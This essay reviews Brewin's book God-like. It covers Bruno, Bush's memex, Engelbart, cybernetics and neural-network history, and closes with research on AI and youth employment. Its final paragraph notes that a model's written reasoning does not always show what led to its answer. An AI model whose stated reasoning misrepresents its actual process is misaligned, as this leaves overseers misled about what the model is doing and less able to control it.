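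Bruno and Bush made similar complaints. Earlier teachers of the art of memory told students to use any church or palace they knew well, although its layout had nothing to do with the material. Bruno wanted the building to fit the contents. By Matteoli's account, a book in three parts with five chapters each would become a palace of three floors with five large rooms on each. Bush objected to alphabetical filing for much the same reason. But Bruno's remedy, with its rooms inside floors and corners inside rooms, looks much like the classes and subclasses that Bush wanted to free the reader from.

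Emanuel Goldberg took out an American patent in 1931 on a machine for searching microfilm, and according to Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded*, Bush seemed unaware of it when he began work on his own. If two engineers could design nearly the same machine within a decade without contact, the much looser resemblance between Bruno's wheels and Bush's machine, three and a half centuries apart, is very weak evidence of influence. On present evidence, Bruno and Bush shared only a motive, which was to hold more knowledge than an unaided memory can.

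Bruno's writings did reach later thinkers by another route. A Strasbourg publisher included three of his treatises in a 1598 edition of Llull's works, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who knew Llull's method, published his own study of combinations in 1666. That route leads towards symbolic logic and calculating machines, and would make a better case for a long lineage than the one in the publisher's description of *God-like*. It does not lead to the memex, a machine for storing and fetching documents.

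### What Engelbart took from Bush

Engelbart was a radar technician in the US Navy, so "ex-sailor" would be more accurate than the publisher's "ex-soldier". He reached the Philippines just after Japan surrendered in 1945. In Hidden Heroes' *A Machine for Thinking*, he recalls finding a Red Cross library in a hut on stilts, where he read Bush's article.

About five years after reading the article, Engelbart was newly engaged and working at an aeronautics laboratory in California when he asked himself what to do with his life. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future* quotes him on his decision to improve how people "could handle complexity and urgency". He imagined people at screens, developing their ideas in words and symbols and working on them together.

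Engelbart set out his plan in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. By augmentation he meant making people better at understanding and solving complex problems. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* gives the goal as "augmentation not automation". Engelbart argued for improving the whole system made up of a person, their language and tools, the methods for using them, and training. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write. The writing was slow and clumsy, and he suggested that a culture with only brick-sized pencils would have written less and so thought differently. A computer might change thinking just as much, but for the better. He gives the example of an architect who designs a building on a screen and sees at once how each change affects the rest.

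Engelbart demonstrated a working system on 9 December 1968, before about two thousand people at a computer conference in San Francisco. Most computers at the time took their instructions from punched cards. In ninety minutes he edited text on a screen, rearranged a shopping list, jumped between documents through links, and mixed words with pictures. He used a mouse, which his team had invented, and a five-key keyset, whose keys could be pressed in 31 combinations. According to Brown University's *Douglas Engelbart and 'The Mother of All Demos'*, he also worked by live video with a colleague at his laboratory some thirty miles away.

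The publisher describes Engelbart that day as "Zeus-like, dealing lightning with both hands". Most of the phrase comes from John Markoff's book *What the Dormouse Said*. *Forty years after the Mother of All Demos* (Lloyd, 2008) reprints the extract, in which Markoff attributes the impression to Chuck Thacker, a computer designer who saw a video of the event later. The extract does not mention Zeus, so someone else probably added the comparison, which fits the title *God-like*. The phrase mentions both hands because Engelbart kept one on the mouse and the other on the keyset, a technique that the Doug Engelbart Institute's guide to the demonstration lists as "driving with both hands".

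Engelbart's debt to Bush is documented. He quoted the essay at length in the 1962 report, and that same year he wrote to Bush that it had probably influenced him quite basically. The links in his system also serve the same purpose as Bush's trails. In a 1999 interview with Barnet, he said that Bush's idea of humans and machines evolving together had inspired him too. This last claim needs some caution, because Bush developed that idea most fully in 1959, long after Engelbart's visits to the hut, and people tend to mix later reading into their memories of what first inspired them.

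Engelbart took the aim and the linking from Bush, but very little of the machinery. Nobody ever built a memex. Bush designed it around microfilm and stayed uncomfortable with digital electronics all his life. Engelbart's system ran on a digital computer, and he had learned from radar that a machine could draw on a screen. The publisher is right to connect the two men, but it wrongly writes as if Engelbart had unveiled Bush's machine.

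### Could any of these machines learn?

Bruno's wheels, the memex of 1945 and Engelbart's system all help a person to remember or think, but none of them learns from data as a language model does. People choose the associations themselves, as when Bruno made Chiron stand for MA or a user links two documents. If these inventions are ancestors of anything, they are much more clearly ancestors of the web page than of ChatGPT.

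Bush later imagined a memex that would learn. In essays of 1959 and 1967, which Barnet discusses, the machine tracks which trails its owner follows, strengthens the ones in frequent use and lets the others fade. It could then search for new material and build a trail while its owner was away. Bush took the idea from a mechanical mouse made by the mathematician Claude Shannon, which found its way through a maze once by trial and error and then ran it without a mistake. This is another documented influence, and it concerns learning itself, but it played no part in the 1945 design that Engelbart read about. Even when he imagined a learning memex, Bush thought creative work would "always be barred to the machine".

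## How does the story reach language models, and what does Brewin conclude from it?

Cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, brings Brewin's story much closer to machines that learn. Norbert Wiener and his colleagues took the name from the Greek *kybernetes*, meaning "helmsman". According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *What can cybernetics and a toaster teach us about cyber security* (2022), the French physicist Ampère had already used the word in the 1830s for the science of civil government. The English word "govern" comes from the same Greek word for steering, through Latin.

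In *The Steersman*, Ahlgren describes the feedback loop that control engineers build into electricity grids: "hold a target, measure the state, take the difference, act to close it". A helmsman does the same when he wants to sail due north and the compass shows the ship heading ten degrees east of north. He turns the rudder to bring the bow back, checks the compass again, finds the ship still four degrees off and eases the rudder. He doesn't need to understand the wind, because he can correct the error whatever caused it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees corrects the temperature of a cold room in the same way.

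The loop works badly when the correction comes late. A heavy ship keeps turning after the rudder is straight, so a helmsman who waits until the compass reads north to straighten it will swing past north to the west and have to correct the other way.

According to the Goodreads reviewer Davide, the last chapter of Brewin's book uses the "good old comparison of the cybernetic helmsman" to discuss how people can govern AI. Plato used an early version of the comparison in the *Republic*, where he likened a badly run city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm though none of them has learned to navigate.

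Davide does not say what steering AI would involve, but Brewin's later work gives some idea. He and three colleagues wrote a chapter of the Institute for the Future of Work's *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025). They distrust long-range forecasts of automation, and recommend involving the people affected early and building "systems for monitoring and intervention on an ongoing basis", which would apply a feedback loop to policy. They also insist that the future of work "is not inexorable and can be shaped", whereas Hilton introduced *God-like* as the history of an impulse that had led people "inexorably" to AI. Brewin's later position fits the image of the helmsman better, because steering requires more than one possible course.

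But a helmsman has one rudder and an agreed destination, whereas rival companies and governments are all trying to steer AI and disagree about where it should go. They also act late. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the law came into force in 2024.

### From a model neuron to the transformer

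In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell. It adds up the signals from other cells and fires if the total meets a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of two, it fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". Networks of such cells can evaluate complicated logical statements, but in this model someone has to choose the connections by hand. Both men belonged to Wiener's circle, so Ahlgren can fairly credit cybernetics with the first neural network.

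In 1948, Claude Shannon, who worked at the telephone research laboratory Bell Labs, wanted to know how far engineers could compress a message, which depends on how predictable it is. To imitate English, he picked a word from a book at random, opened another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word after it. He then repeated the search with the new word. One result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". It sounds like English for a few words at a time, because each word depends only on the one before.

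In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections, or weights. Whenever it gave a wrong answer, a rule changed the weights that had contributed to the mistake. After fifty attempts it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. But a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't learn "one or the other, but not both". Extra layers remove this limit, but Rosenblatt's rule couldn't identify which weights in the middle layers had contributed to an error.

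Backpropagation solves that problem. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. Several researchers derived the method independently, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

The last step in this short list is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Most earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time and tended to lose information from the beginning. A transformer compares the words of a passage with one another directly and gives more weight to the relevant ones, which is called attention. For example, when continuing "The helmsman, who had quarrelled with the cook, turned the", a model predicts better if it gives more weight to "helmsman" than to "cook". Transformers can also process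 all the words of a training passage in parallel, which made it practical to train them on enormous amounts of text.

For example, suppose that at one training step the text reads "The helmsman turned the wheel", and the model, given the first four words, has only three candidates for the fifth. It gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then divides each result by their total, 11.11.

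| Candidate | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corner | 2.00 | 67% | 1.93 | 64% |
| wheel | 1.00 | 24% | 1.08 | 27% |
| soup | 0.00 | 9% | −0.01 | 9% |

The model gives a higher probability to "corner" than to "wheel", the correct answer. Backpropagation calculates whether to raise or lower each weight, and one small adjustment increases the probability of "wheel" by three percentage points. A real model selects from many thousands of words and word fragments.

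Training is therefore also a feedback loop, with the actual next word as the target. Unlike the helmsman's loop, which changes the ship's course, training changes the machine itself. It corrects the machine's predictions towards what people wrote, whether or not that was true.

None of the episodes that the publisher of Brewin's book lists supplied a step in this sequence. McCulloch and Pitts cited only three works in their 1943 paper, all on logic. The book may well discuss some of these steps in the postwar history that Tad DeLay mentions, but neither the publisher nor any named reader mentions McCulloch, Rosenblatt or the transformer.

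Brewin traces the desire for artificial intelligence rather than the engineering behind it, which limits what the book can explain. If people have had that desire for five hundred years, it can't explain why ChatGPT arrived in 2022 rather than 1962. It also doesn't fit some of the steps toward language models well. Shannon was studying communication, and the Google researchers tested the transformer mainly on translation. The desire may explain the investment better than the inventions. OpenAI's founders set out to build a machine with general intelligence, and investors gave the company billions of dollars to try.

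### Does technology bring rest?

In the Sabbath passage in the conclusion of *God-like*, Brewin gives his own, less grand account of the impulse, which is that people use technology to get out of work. He writes that the television remote control turned watching into "a long-form sacrament of immobility". The passage ends with Christ's invitation to the heavy laden to come and rest. This comes straight after the remote control, so it is presumably a joke about gadgets offering what a saviour once promised.

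The webcam is his best example. Cambridge researchers pointed one at their coffee pot in 1991, which saved them from walking to an empty pot, though someone still had to make the coffee.

Research by Brewin's colleagues at the Institute for the Future of Work, which lists him as a member of the review team, complicates the story. It found that new workplace technologies "don't necessarily lead to less dull, dangerous and dirty work". Jobs often become more routine and intense, and leave workers less discretion. The wish to escape work may explain why people buy machines for their kitchens, but at work the employer usually decides what happens to the time a machine saves, and can ask for more output instead of letting workers leave early.

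The book's other known conclusion is a call to community, which Tripp Fuller admires and describes in the notes to Homebrewed Christianity as "without an addiction to nostalgia or an allergy to the sacred". Neither Fuller nor Davide explains what such a community would do about AI. Brewin's writing on employment is more specific.

### Is AI replacing workers?

Brewin (2025) wrote *Are the robots coming?* for the wealth manager JM Finn eighteen months after the book came out. He argued that current research does not support a future of "wholesale replacement of human labour by AI systems". He thought it hard to separate AI's effects on jobs from those of tariffs, a slowdown in venture capital and the end of technology firms' Covid hiring boom. He worried that firms would believe the hype and rush to replace people. He also wrote that wholesale replacement offers no vision of a healthy society,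 a value judgment that does not depend on employment figures.

His alternative is to involve workers in how firms design and introduce AI. The evidence comes from the Pissarides Review, whose researchers surveyed 1,000 UK firms and carried out twelve case studies of technologies ranging from surgical robots to AI transcription. Brewin reports that firms with "high engagement" policies, which means keeping workers informed, consulting them and paying for training, gained more good jobs and better skills from new technology.

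The advice is sensible, but the survey is weaker support than he suggests. The respondents were senior executives, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics*, and Personnel Today reports that more than two-thirds of them felt that AI improved job quality. Managers who are proud of consulting their staff may also be inclined to think the adoption went well. Well-run firms may both consult more and choose better technology, in which case the better results would be wrongly credited to consultation rather than to good management in general. The survey covered technology adopted in the three years up to 2023, so it mostly predates the spread of ChatGPT. On productivity, *Firm level adoption of AI and automation technologies Case Studies Report* (2024) calls the relationship "nuanced", while Brewin writes of "environments where productivity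 will increase".

More recent evidence supports Brewin on wholesale replacement, but points to a problem for the young. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare jobs by how much of the work AI could do. It finds no economy-wide loss of jobs. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the most exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the others had 110, a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025.

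Employers seem to have opened the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and experienced workers have seen nothing comparable. A plausible explanation from Brynjolfsson and colleagues is that language models are good at applying written knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer, but worse at replacing what people learn through practice.

Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026), replying to an earlier version of the study, found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. In their revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed young workers had roughly regained their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. They also concede that the gap shrinks when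 they account for education, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

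The evidence for blaming AI is weakest in Canada. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later study by the agency reached the conclusion in its title.

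If AI is behind part of the American and French declines, Brewin's remedy doesn't help the people losing out, because a firm can consult only the workers it has and it never hired them. The American data better support his preference for technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, since employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to complement their own work.

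### What has changed since March 2024?

Shortly before *God-like* was published, Hilton's notes mentioned OpenAI's video generator Sora as the latest novelty. By September 2025 Brewin was describing "a barrage of advertisements for AI Agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) focuses on AI systems whose capabilities are "improving rapidly", and says that the evidence does not yet answer many of the most important policy questions.

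Even the measured view of AI's limits that DeLay admired dates from early 2024, so it needs rechecking. The claim about wholesale replacement does too, because employment figures reflect what employers did with earlier, weaker systems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they do not know whether the trends they found will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

Brewin's caution about control has held up better. To control an AI model, people need a reliable way to tell what it is doing, and one of the best has been the written reasoning that many newer models produce before they answer. But that reasoning does not always show what led a model to its answer, so people who rely on it may be misled.
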